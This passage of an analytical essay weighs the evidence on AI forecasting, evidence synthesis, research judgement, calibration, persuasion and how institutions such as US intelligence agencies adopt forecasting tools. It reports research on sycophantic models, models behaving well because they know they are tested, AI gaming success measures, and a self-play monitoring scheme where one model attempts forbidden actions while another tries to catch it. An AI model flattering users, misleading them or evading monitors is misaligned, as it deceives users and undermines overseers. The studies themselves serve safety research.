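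Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and revise do better. Good Judgment sells forecasts made by people, so it has an interest in the answer, but its complaint that AI systems copy market prices has independent support. ForecastBench shows AI systems the current market price for questions taken from prediction markets, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, counted 442 entrants that scored worse than the price they were shown and none that reliably beat it. The superforecasters' median did not reliably beat it either. A program that repeated the price would therefore rank near the top on the market questions, which are half of the test, so a high score on them is weak evidence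 of good judgement.

Older claims that AI had matched the superforecasters had a different weakness, which makes the live results of 2026 better evidence. In November 2025 *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that its system had matched them on ForecastBench, but it used questions that had already been settled, and a search engine can reveal the answers to such questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* put the leak at 1.65% of search results. It considered the report the most careful of its kind but still did not accept the claim.

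An AI also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, says it took him under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars' worth of data and computing. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Hindustan Times notes that the entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world. Even so, Liang's win weakens the case for a large programme to build forecasting tools, because one person nearly matched such a programme in his spare time.

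Part of the explanation may be that forecasting needs less wisdom than people thought. A forecaster who works with Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that people often rely on judgement because the analysis would take them too long. An AI system can do the analysis. For a question about Ethiopia, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the electoral board's documents. For a different question, it followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travel plans. The system could do in half an hour what would take the writer a week.

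### Forecasts that decisions depend on

Most questions in these contests take the form "will this happen by June?" Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know what will happen if the company releases it and what will happen if it does not. Astral Codex Ten lists several such gaps after conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute.

About a year earlier, the Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another occurs. Its staff expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still worse than the best superforecasters in late 2026, but a proper measurement was some months away.

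Even a good conditional forecast can mislead people about cause and effect. If a party wins an election because the economy is already bad, the economy will probably also be bad the year after, although the party did not cause that. Likewise, a company might have more incidents after adding safeguards because it adds them when it expects trouble. An AI forecaster could try to allow for this by making a separate forecast for every combination of the other relevant factors. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which would be tedious for people to forecast but easy for an AI. At least one firm does something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. The Institute is experimenting with Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Results from a game may not carry over to governments, but they would at least show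 whether AI systems can distinguish causation from correlation.

Forecasts about AI have been unusually bad. Superforecasters, both human and artificial, have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year, which Astral Codex Ten counts among their failures. Some experts regard these errors as one mistake, since all AI abilities rise together, and expect the forecasts to become accurate later. Others suspect that the usual method, starting from how often similar things happened in the past, works badly in a field that is changing this fast. Telling an AI forecaster to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't help either, because according to the Institute's staff, it then raises all its estimates about AI without working out what the assumption implies.

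The problem Finnveden raised with forecasts beyond about a year also remains. The Metaculus Cup covers only about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

On premise 3, the forecasting evidence is clearer for short-term forecasts than for long-term ones. Ordinary AI progress is producing tools that would have helped OpenAI estimate how often a model might misbehave in the next month. It may also be producing tools that would help a government decide whether a treaty will lower the risk in 2030, but nobody could prove that to the government.

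### Gathering and checking evidence

Systematic reviews, in which medical researchers collect and combine every study on a question, are an unusually clear test of evidence synthesis because they follow written rules about which studies to include, so a tester can count the errors. Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, built a system called otto-SR and compared it with pairs of human reviewers. It found 96.7% of the relevant studies, against 81.7% for the humans, and was about equally good at rejecting irrelevant ones. It also extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, against 79.7% for the humans. The team then reproduced and updated 12 published reviews in two days, work they thought would normally take about 12 person-years. The margins are large, although the team tested its own system and the paper was a preprint.

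AI tools did much worse on broader questions in the same year. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess more than 3,000 answers about the news from four popular AI assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources, and major inaccuracies in 20%. Those assistants have since changed, so the figures probably no longer reflect what AI can do, but they show the quality of the answers millions of people were getting when far better results were possible with a specialised system.

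The models behind such products still differ widely in accuracy. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, checked the factual claims that AI systems and people made in conversations about politics. Some models were more accurate on average than the human participants, and others were far less accurate. The capability needed for evidence tools therefore largely exists, but whether users get it depends on which model a firm chooses and how much checking it pays for. A company that sells to medical researchers has a stronger reason to pay for accuracy than one that offers a free assistant.

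Counting errors also has limits, because a summary can be accurate sentence by sentence and still leave out the most important study or give a weak study too much weight. Medical reviewers have rules for weighing studies, but there are no agreed rules for weighing a leaked email against a benchmark result when judging whether an AI company is being careful.

### Judging what research is worth doing

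A LessWrong reader's version of the redundancy objection is that AI able to take over AI research must already reason well. The objection therefore depends largely on whether AI can do research without good judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A repeat on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be hard on work that differs from their own. Still, the agents failed at the part that needed judgement, though they managed the work that a computer could test.

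Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, explains this pattern with five features of a task: how easily someone can check the result, how precisely the task is specified, how quickly feedback comes, how much training data exists and how many fields the task combines. Running a defined experiment scores well on all five, and in March 2026 Africa expected AI to take over nearly all such work in alignment within 6 to 12 months. Two other tasks score badly. One is turning a vague worry, such as that a model might deceive its developers, into a question that an experiment could answer. The other is deciding which questions deserve the effort, or research taste. He expected AI to make people perhaps twice as productive at the first, and did not expect it to take over the second within 18 months.

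His forecast deserves some suspicion because he thinks strategic judgement will be the last thing AI automates, and he calls it his own team's core function. He found hardly any numbers on how well AI turns vague worries into precise questions, and relied on conversations with other researchers. He also says he could be wrong, since progress could jump suddenly if systems can achieve taste by searching through many options or if somebody finds a quick way to check claims about alignment.

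AI can improve sharply at a checkable skill such as mathematics. Africa put the best score on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, at 37.5% in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that level, according to QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Nobody has published comparable scores over time for research taste, so it may be improving as fast, or hardly at all. This uncertainty is a reason to doubt the reader's argument. If AI speeds up only narrow abilities at first, as Cunningham and colleagues think likely, nobody may know whether it also has the judgement to advise on what to do next.

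### Admitting doubt and disagreeing with the user

Good advice has to include a level of confidence. When outcomes become known, developers can correct a badly calibrated model with simple arithmetic. They compare its past probabilities with what happened and adjust new ones, for instance by lowering 95% to 88% if the model has been overconfident. Metaculus found that this improved the bots' Brier scores (the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better) by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The gain is small but dependable, and *AIA Forecaster* applies the same correction as its last step.

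On ordinary factual questions, models have a different problem, which comes from how companies test them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) points out that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model does better by guessing. OpenAI compared two of its models on a test of short factual questions. One answered almost everything, and was right 24% of the time and wrong 75%. The other declined about half of the questions, and was right 22% of the time and wrong 26%. A leaderboard that counts correct answers would rank the first model higher, although most people would rather have the second as an adviser. Changing the scoring is technically easy, but the companies and researchers who run the tests would have to do it.

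Sycophancy is harder to fix, because users like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they approved of what users had done about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving somebody. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who got flattering answers became surer that they were right in a dispute and less willing to make amends. They also rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and wanted to use it again. Companies have changed their models since then, but that doesn't change what users prefer. The redundancy objection relies partly on commercial incentives to produce good reasoning tools, but here those incentives may lead firms to build worse advisers.

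### Persuasion came early

An AI system could be very good at changing minds before it is reliably right. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this has already happened, at least in writing. The researchers ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The best performers could win £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics and were paid to prepare.

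The AI systems moved people by about 14 points more than a conversation on a neutral subject did. The effect was 8.3 points for debaters, 7.2 for tournament winners, 6.9 for professional fundraisers and 4.7 for ordinary people. Forty-three debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose only to 9.7 points, and no individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for fundraisers whose company had spent seven years collecting for the charity.

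Speed and volume explain most of the gap. The AI wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made 12. The number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across groups, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt they had been lied to.

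Five to ten months later, the AI's influence had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes in conversation, which few voters would do. So the study does not show that AI can permanently change what a population believes. Seeing many more claims could also leave people better informed if the claims were true.

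A narrower and more worrying implication for reasoning tools is that developers can make AI more persuasive quickly, even by accident if they train on users' approval, because a researcher can measure within a quarter of an hour whether someone's opinion moved. Users cannot rely on the feeling of having learned something, since false claims were as strongly linked to that feeling as true ones. Epistemic misalignment would be hardest to spot in this setting, and a mediocre early tool could win trust it did not deserve.

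### Where the default is enough

The record supports a different verdict for each kind of tool.

| Kind of tool or ability | What the evidence shows | Does the default look sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts up to a few months ahead | The best bots roughly tied with professionals in 2026 | Yes |
| Conditional and causal forecasts | Worse than superforecasters, by experts' impression | Lagging, with better tests under way |
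| Forecasts of AI progress | Repeated underestimates by people and AI | Lagging |
| Forecasts years ahead | No track record yet | Nobody can measure it |
| Evidence synthesis under written rules | Better than pairs of human reviewers in one 2025 trial | Probably |
| General fact-checking | Accuracy differs widely between models | Possible, but the market does not ensure it |
| Research judgement | Authors rejected both results in a small trial | Lagging, and hardly measured |
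| Calibration | Simple corrections work where outcomes arrive | Yes for short-range questions, unknown elsewhere |
| Resistance to sycophancy | Users preferred flattering answers in 2025 | Lagging, because of demand |
| Persuasion | AI beat every group of people tested | It arrived first |

The redundancy objection succeeds against a plan to build a general forecaster for short-range questions. Start-ups and hobbyists have already built such forecasters, before AI companies have fully automated their research, so the reply that these tools would come too late is wrong in this case. A further grant would mostly duplicate their work, though it might still be worthwhile to help a ministry or an AI company adopt an existing forecaster.

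The objection is much weaker for tools that would advise on strategy, even if research is automated. Automated developers could write the software for a strategic adviser in days, but they would still lack a way to tell whether its advice was good. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden therefore recommend starting now on inputs that more AI labour might not speed up, such as collecting people's judgements about what wise decisions look like. Those preparations will prove unnecessary if AI models' judgement improves as fast as their mathematics, but nobody has a measurement that would show this in advance.

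## Which preparations made now will still be useful with later models?

A record of how experienced people weigh evidence takes as long to make as the work it records, however easy it becomes to write software. Partly for this reason, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden single out such inputs as worth starting early. Much of what else people could build today will be of little use in two years, because better models will do the same job unaided. Premise 4, that the benefits of work done now last until the critical period, may therefore hold for only some preparations.

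### What makes work last

In the essay where he became choosier about projects, Finnveden gives two criteria. First, the work should rely on computation rather than on knowledge that people have written in by hand, such as a set of rules for grading newspapers, so that it becomes more useful as computing power grows. Second, nobody else should be about to do it better, which rules out a general research assistant. AI companies have huge incentives to build agents that work for longer and navigate websites, so he would leave that to them.

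Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn of risks besides displacing what a company would have spent. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities, and automation may eventually make a whole project trivial to copy. A project may also become irrelevant, either because it stops working with new systems or because new systems no longer need it. The two recommend aiming at the near future, which is easier to predict, and favoring general resources, such as good datasets, over improvements fitted to one model.

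However, preparations may not need to stay useful for long. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a post by a member of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, concedes that AI as capable as the best human safety researchers will make almost all of today's preparation obsolete. Preparing now is meant to give a head start of a few months or years, so that each generation of AI can immediately help make the next one safer. By that standard, a preparation for epistemic AI succeeds if it still provides a head start when the critical decisions are made.

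### Judgements and known errors

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden recommend building a collection of judgements. Each record might describe a decision as it looked at the time, what several experienced people would have chosen and why, and what happened in the end. This would be slow because it needs so much expert attention. If three people each spend two hours on each of 2,000 cases, that is 12,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work for one person. AI could write up the cases, but if it also supplied the judgements, the collection would only reflect the judgement AI already has.

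A dataset of human judgments can stay useful with later models. A better model can learn more from the same examples, and people can still use them to test a model that has nothing left to learn from the dataset. Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" warns against relying on human knowledge, but its examples were systems whose builders wrote their knowledge into the method, and a dataset leaves the method open. The dataset stops being useful for training once models judge better than the people who made it. It stops being useful as a test once models have been trained on the answers, which could happen soon after publication unless its owners keep part of it private.

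Experts also sometimes disagree by a lot. In early 2024, two people debated the origins of COVID-19 for 15 hours with $100,000 at stake, and both judges decided firmly for an animal origin. But six independent statistical analyses of the same evidence differed by 23 orders of magnitude (Sourbut and Jacobson, 2026, *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*). Datasets should store the reasons and disagreements along with the verdict, because a model trained on the verdict alone would learn that the question was easy.

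Known errors are a safer kind of example, because somebody has already shown that an accepted claim was wrong. *Judging Criteria*, a guide for the judges of a 2026 competition, names several people and projects that find such errors. Data Colada has exposed fraud in scientific datasets, Elisabeth Bik finds suspicious images in scientific papers, and Transparent Replications compares what psychologists measured with how they described it. A developer could give a tool the original papers and count how many of the known errors it finds. This test would cover only errors that people have caught, so a tool with a perfect score might still miss kinds that nobody has noticed.

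### Recording researchers at work

Published papers leave out most of the ideas researchers dropped, and why they dropped them. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden propose that anyone who wants to automate a type of research could record the internal discussions of people doing it now. A useful system would store meetings, drafts and comments, and later link each choice to how the project turned out. The software might take days to write, but recording a year of discussion takes a year, and the projects' results take longer. These records would be directly relevant to research taste, which Africa did not expect AI to take over within 18 months.

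AI might not need such recordings, since it could develop taste by running thousands of its own experiments where these are cheap. AI companies also have their own stores of messages and code reviews, so recording AI researchers probably fails Finnveden's second test. Recording them may also be risky, since Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt note that automating research in one area can help automate it in another, and so bring powerful AI closer.

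Better subjects for recording might be people whose work the companies do not do, such as treaty negotiators or the analysts who summarise evidence for ministers. But they have strong reasons to refuse, and people who know they are being recorded may stop voicing the half-formed doubts that make the recordings valuable. If they agreed, the recordings would still be useful once models no longer needed them for training, because they would show how such people reasoned before they had AI advisers, which nobody could record later.

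The Apollo post suggests a preparation that takes less work. Once AI can carry out projects, people will mostly define them and judge the results, so some researchers should already be writing detailed proposals and ways of measuring success. A proposal takes days to write and remains useful until AI can write a better one. The measures may stay useful longer, because an AI system could game them to get credit for bad work, and people will need to have thought about that in advance.

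### Writing and settling forecasting questions

Finnveden's short-range forecaster depends on models that write and settle their own questions. Each question needs a closing date and an exact rule for settling it, and another model has to reject vague or trivial questions. In August 2024 Finnveden worried that models might not be quite good enough to make this easy.

Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch, in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), had AI agents write 1,499 questions and resolve them several months later. They estimated that about 96% of the questions were clear and checkable, a higher rate than on Metaculus, and that the agents resolved about 95% correctly. Such questions can also be used to train forecasting models. Chandak and colleagues, in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), trained a small model on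 questions written automatically from news reports and found that it matched much larger commercial models.

A 5% error rate in the recorded answers matters little for common events but a lot for rare ones. If errors are equally likely in both directions, events that happen 90% of the time will appear to happen 86% of the time. But events that happen 1% of the time will appear to happen 5.9% of the time, because most of the recorded cases will be mistakes. A forecaster trained on those answers would learn to overstate the probability of such rare events about sixfold, and many questions about catastrophes concern rare events. People would need to check the surprising answers by hand.

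A team could build a system like this in months, and a later model could probably help to rebuild it in days, so the software passes Finnveden's first test but not the second. The archive of past forecasts is different, because no amount of later AI labour can produce a forecast made in 2026. An organisation can start the archive early at little expense, even with a mediocre system, and switch to better models as they appear.

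### Models that stop at a date

Forecasts for years ahead have no such archive yet. Developers could get around this by training a model only on text written before some date and asking it about later events. A model trained only on text up to 2015 could forecast events in 2025, and developers could immediately check which ways of reasoning work for forecasts ten years ahead. Finnveden imagines models trained without any data from the last three, 30 or even 300 years.

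The hard part is dating the text. Developers could check whether a page appears in an old copy of the web, read the date on the page, or ask a model to guess. Pages change after publication, so an article dated 2015 may contain a correction from 2018. Treating a new page as old is the worse mistake because it can give away the answer, while treating an old page as new only leaves the model with a bit less to read. Halawi and colleagues, who built an early forecasting system, avoided the problem by using only a few websites with reliable dates, which cut the system off from most of the web.

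Another approach is to train one large model on its training data in chronological order and save copies along the way, so that a single run produces a series of models with different cut-off dates. The company would have to choose this order before an expensive run begins. Learning in date order might also make the final model worse. Developers often show a model the same text more than once, and it is unclear how to do that without mixing old and new. Small trials now could settle these questions before a company risks a large run.

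Some small models have been trained only on text from before a given date. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He et al., 2025) describes a series of models, each trained only on the text available at its point in time, which remained competitive on ordinary language tests. Ranke-4B, from historians and economists at the universities of Zurich and Cologne, is a family of models whose training text stops at dates between 1913 and 1946. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, so their failures are weak evidence about how well a strong reasoner could have foreseen the 1930s. A larger model would need more text than survives from the period, and extra text written by a present-day model might reveal later events.

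Later developers with more computing power would quickly replace any such model, but they would still need the dated text, the list of leaks that earlier teams had found, and the results of the small trials. We can also learn only a limited amount about AI from these models. Questions about the twentieth century all draw on the same history, so a thousand of them are not a thousand independent tests, and a method that predicted trade or elections well might do badly on an unprecedented takeoff.

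### Tests of honesty and calibration

Independent evaluators could publish several measures of a model's honesty. Finnveden suggests counting how many of its statements are clearly false, checking whether it contradicts itself with different audiences, and comparing its answers to neutral questions with its answers to similar questions where its developer has a commercial interest. Evaluators could also test people on a subject before and after they talk to the model about it. If their scores drop, the model may be misleading them even if each of its sentences is true.

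The first version of such a test takes weeks or months to write. Tests of ability stop being useful when models get everything right, as nearly happened with FrontierMath's hardest level within six months. Tests of honesty can become misleading, which is worse. The Apollo post warns that a model may behave well because it knows it is being tested, and it concludes that developers need ways to detect this awareness before they run alignment tests. An old honesty test could therefore give better scores to newer models that are no more honest. Evaluators would have to keep writing new questions, but their methods, their independence and their series of past results would remain useful.

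Calibration tests stay useful longer because testers can keep asking about future events, whose answers no model has seen. They also partly pass Finnveden's second test, since companies compete on how many questions their models get right and have less reason to publish how often their models are confidently wrong.

Experiments on people are the most urgent preparation. Researchers can rerun an old model in 2030, or train a new one only on data from before a chosen date, but they cannot make people forget what has happened. Finnveden proposes having people make forecasts with AI help while a second team tries to make the AI mislead them as subtly as possible. If the people fail to notice, nobody should rely on AI advice in that area without another reason to trust the system. Each round lasts until the forecast questions are settled. Later models will mislead in new ways, so researchers would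 have to repeat the experiment, but they would already know how to run it and what people's unaided forecasts looked like.

### Self-play

In self-play, a system improves by competing against copies of itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess this way in 2017, with no human games to copy, because the rules of chess determine who has won. A similar method for reasoning would let developers turn computing power directly into better judgement, so it meets Finnveden's first criterion better than any other preparation.

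Training two AI systems against each other requires a reliable way to decide which one wins. The Apollo post describes such a method for monitoring. One system tries to do something forbidden in a realistic computer environment, such as writing a particular phrase into a file, and the other tries to catch it. A simple program then checks whether the phrase is there. Both systems improve, and the post suggests that a developer could spend a million dollars or more on this training and see steady gains. Fact-checking might work the same way if one system planted false claims in accurate reports and another looked for them.

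When two copies of a model argue about whether a treaty is wise, no program can check which one is right. If a third copy picks the winner, the debaters will learn to persuade it, and its errors may grow. An error that shrinks by 10% each round is about a third of its original size after ten rounds, while one that grows by 10% is 2.6 times as large. Developers may not be able to tell whether the errors are shrinking or growing.

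Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden argue for working early on self-play designs for judgement because models may be able to learn a great deal from a good design before they can invent one. The work is mostly thinking and small experiments, over months or perhaps years, and nobody knows whether a good design exists. If a later model could invent its own, the work would be unnecessary, although the record of failed designs might still help it avoid some mistakes.

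### What a scaffold adds, and for how long

A model may have a latent capability, an ability that appears only with the right scaffold (the software around the model). Suppose a model has to solve a long series of unfamiliar puzzles. It solves half of them when the software only presents each puzzle and passes on its moves, because it loses track of what it found earlier. The same model solves nearly all of them when the software also saves its notes and shows them to it again as they become relevant. Anyone who saw only the first result would badly underestimate the model.

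A scaffold of this kind should help most with long tasks in which the model has to keep track of what it has learned. Some reasoning work is like that, such as reading months of server records to find out whose agents attacked a website, or checking a thousand studies against the rules of a medical review. People can also see whether a new scaffold has helped with these tasks.

Note-keeping software may help much less with judgement than with puzzles. A puzzle answer can be checked against a solution, but nobody can immediately score advice on whether to release a model. An AI adviser with better notes might have every relevant document in view and still weigh them badly. Success on puzzles also wouldn't show that today's models would have excellent strategic judgement if given the right software. A model's maker can also build note-keeping software, so an outside team might spend a year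 on it and find that the maker had done it better.

Forecasting gives some idea of how long a scaffold stays useful. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al., February 2024) describes a system that searched for news, summarised it, reasoned about it in several ways and combined the answers. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.179, against 0.208 for the best model without the scaffold and 0.149 for the crowd of human forecasters. The scaffold closed about half the gap between the model and the crowd. About a year and a half later, Janna Lu tested newer general models on 464 Metaculus questions, and the best of them seemed to beat the human crowd, although expert forecasters were still well ahead. The questions differed, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the newer models had apparently improved by more than the 2024 scaffold had added.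 Lu still supplied the models with news articles, so the search step remained, but much of the rest of the scaffold was no longer necessary.

In the Metaculus contests, a good scaffold helped about as much as nine months of model progress, so a scaffold kept on its old model would fall behind a new model without one after about nine months. Moving the scaffold to the new model might preserve some of the lead. The Apollo post recommends preparing for this with procedures that let developers plug in a new model on the day it appears, after testing whether it is safe to use. Developers of a reasoning tool could keep a fixed set of questions from its users, compare each new model on them with and without each part of the scaffold, and remove the parts that no longer help.

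Writing the software early gains little, since Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* reports that the cost of building these tools has already fallen dramatically. Software engineers cannot quickly rebuild a scaffold's permissions and habits, such as a company's agreement to let the tool read its incident records or a list of the mistakes users have reported. On present evidence, premise 4 is much more convincing for these and for dated records than for code.

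### A fellowship and a competition

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which helps start new organisations, has paid for both kinds of work. Its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* ran for 12 weeks from July to October 2025 and offered $25,000 to $50,000 to each participant. Participants were to write plans, build prototypes and present them to funders. Twelve weeks is long enough to build a scaffold but far too short to establish a track record or collect a dataset with outcomes.

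A reply apparently from the organisers, in the comments on an article in Forethought's newsletter, says people are continuing several of the projects beyond the fellowship, in several cases with FLF's support. This is encouraging but weak evidence of durability, because a project can continue on its funder's money without having many users.

nathanpmyoung's *World's First AI Community Note* shows how quickly a scaffold changes. It describes an AI system he built to write Community Notes, the corrections that users of the social network X attach to misleading posts. The system often claimed that an event had not happened when it had seen only a few search results. He planned to make it search for keywords, because the wording of a post was often biased or confusing, and to filter out bad notes more strictly. He said his description was already slightly out of date, and that he would never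 have published it if he had revised it after every update. He was also building tools to compare note-writers, which could be useful for longer than any one writer.

This type of tool caught on. X began to accept automated notes in July 2025, and in the first three weeks of May 2026 eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes that readers could see, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Indicator describes the bots as anonymous, so we can't tell from its figures whether the fellowship's system was among them. But the figures suggest that others would have built such tools without the fellowship, a situation that funders should avoid under Finnveden's second criterion.

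FLF's 2026 competition came closer to his criteria. It set aside about $200,000 for methods of using AI to investigate disputed questions, with three test cases: the origins of COVID-19, whether a particle accelerator might create a black hole, and whether eggs are healthy. *Judging Criteria* includes whether a method improves with better models and more computing power, whether it depends on any single hand-designed step, and whether another team could extend its results. Entries had to be meaningfully better than ordinary AI research tools on the same question, and judges were to prefer a clear method with a rough prototype to a polished product whose workings were hidden.

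Entries closed on 19 July 2026, so it is too early to know how long the methods will stay useful. The comparison with ordinary tools will also go out of date, since an entry that beat them in July may not beat the ones available a year later. FLF could check this cheaply by rerunning the best entries on the same three cases whenever a new leading model comes out.

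## How long do institutions take to adopt and trust a decision tool?

A method that won every one of FLF's reruns would help nobody until decision-makers used it. Good AI tools already exist for short-range forecasting, so the case for starting early there now depends on how long institutions take to adopt a tool and to trust it for good reasons.

### The parts of the lag

A ministry that wants an AI forecaster has to buy one, clear it for use with sensitive records, connect it to those records and teach staff to use it. It also has to track the forecasts long enough to learn when to trust them, and decide who may act on them. More AI labour would greatly speed up some of these steps but barely speed up others.

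| Part of the lag | What takes the time | What more AI labour could do |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Requirements, competing bids, budget cycles | Draft and check the documents, but not bring forward a budget |
| Security clearance | Checks on the software and on the people who run it | Test software quickly; do much less about checks on people |
| Integration | Connecting the tool to records and older systems | Most of the work |
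| Training | Staff learning what the tool does well and badly | Supply better teaching, though staff still need practice |
| Track record | Waiting for outcomes | Make more forecasts at once, but not make events happen sooner |
| Legal authority | Laws, mandates, and responsibility for mistakes | Draft the text, which people must then agree on |

In the US government, security checks on software are easier to automate than checks on people. A cloud service generally has to pass an authorisation programme called FedRAMP before federal agencies use it. This often took a year or more, but in 2025 the programme began to replace much of the paperwork with automated checks. In late 2024 a new top-secret clearance for a person took about eight months, even leaving out the slowest tenth of cases, according to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which does the checking.

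Governments can speed up some steps of adoption. Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, reports that a June 2026 memorandum told American intelligence agencies to buy AI faster. The same summer, CIA director John Ratcliffe said the agency could not wait for a "risk-free approach" to new technology, because none exists (DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, quotes him at more length). But faster buying does not speed up the later steps. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*, a 2026 opinion article, describes analysts who get an answer from AI in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate, or for someone to validate the sources and approve the report.

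How much AI labour speeds up adoption depends on which steps can overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that buying a tool takes six months, integrating it another six and training users three, while building a live track record takes 12 months and can happen at the same time. The lag, counted from when buying starts, is 15 months. If AI labour cuts integration to one month, the tool is ready after ten months, but the lag only falls to 12 because users are waiting for the track record. Starting the record two months before buying starts would cut the lag to ten months.

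AI companies skip several of these steps when they use their own models, because they don't have to run a tender or ask another organisation for access to their own records. Long lags are therefore a better argument for preparing governments than for preparing the companies.

### Forecasting in American intelligence

American agencies have tried to adopt better forecasting for three decades. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) lists 14 government programmes begun since 1994, of which 11 had closed. Some of these were research projects that had run their course, but the crowdsourced programmes largely stalled or died out, according to the paper. One of the 14, a market in which people would have traded on geopolitical events, opened and closed in 2003 amid controversy about betting on national security.

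IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, paid for the best-known programme, a tournament that ran from 2010 to 2015. Teams of researchers competed to combine many people's probability estimates into one accurate forecast. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won by training people to avoid common biases, putting them in teams, and giving extra weight to the best forecasters, whom it called superforecasters.

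In 2010 IARPA also helped to launch a prediction market on the agencies' classified network. Staff bought and sold options that paid out if an event happened, so an option's price served as an estimate of the event's probability. They traded in points to avoid conflicts of interest. Around 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes how the National Intelligence Council took over responsibility for putting the market's forecasts into intelligence reports, then handed the programme back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside a research agency's job, and funding ran out in 2020. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited the market.

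The tournament had even less effect on the agencies' reports. The agencies circulated the winning team's training material, but nobody Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include poll forecasts in a finished report.

The 25 national security professionals interviewed, who knew these programmes, mostly described causes that had little to do with the software. Sixty percent described bureaucratic obstacles. Analysts gained nothing by citing the market, no office was responsible for making them do so, and a numerical record could expose a manager's mistakes. Fifty-six percent mentioned a lack of interest among decision-makers. One interviewee argued that few high-stakes choices depend on whether a chance is 20% or 40%. Forty-eight percent said that people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% mentioned difficulty of use, and 8% distrust of an unfamiliar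 method. These are perceptions, the researchers found most of the interviewees through earlier forecasting work, and Horowitz has long argued for such platforms. Still, so few complained about the software that it is hard to believe a better interface would have saved the market.

The analysts' doubts about accuracy may have been more reasonable than the forecasters think. Stastny and Lehner (2018) concluded that the market was significantly more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. But the reports mostly used words where the market used numbers, so five outside analysts read them and supplied the probabilities the wording seemed to imply. Mandel (2019) disputed the conclusion in *Too soon to tell...*. Specialists were still arguing about whether the market was more accurate than the reports after nearly a decade and 190,000 forecasts.

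The public successor has now ended too. It began as Foretell at Georgetown University, became INFER at the University of Maryland, and then moved to the research organisation RAND. RAND (2024) announced that it wanted to build the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions, and RAND (2025) repeated that goal in May. The site is now a read-only RAND archive, with a record of 3,433 forecasters and 298 scored questions. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo for the administration that took office in 2025, had suggested RAND's programme as one possible home for a new official effort. The memo attributed most of the earlier failures to internal politics.

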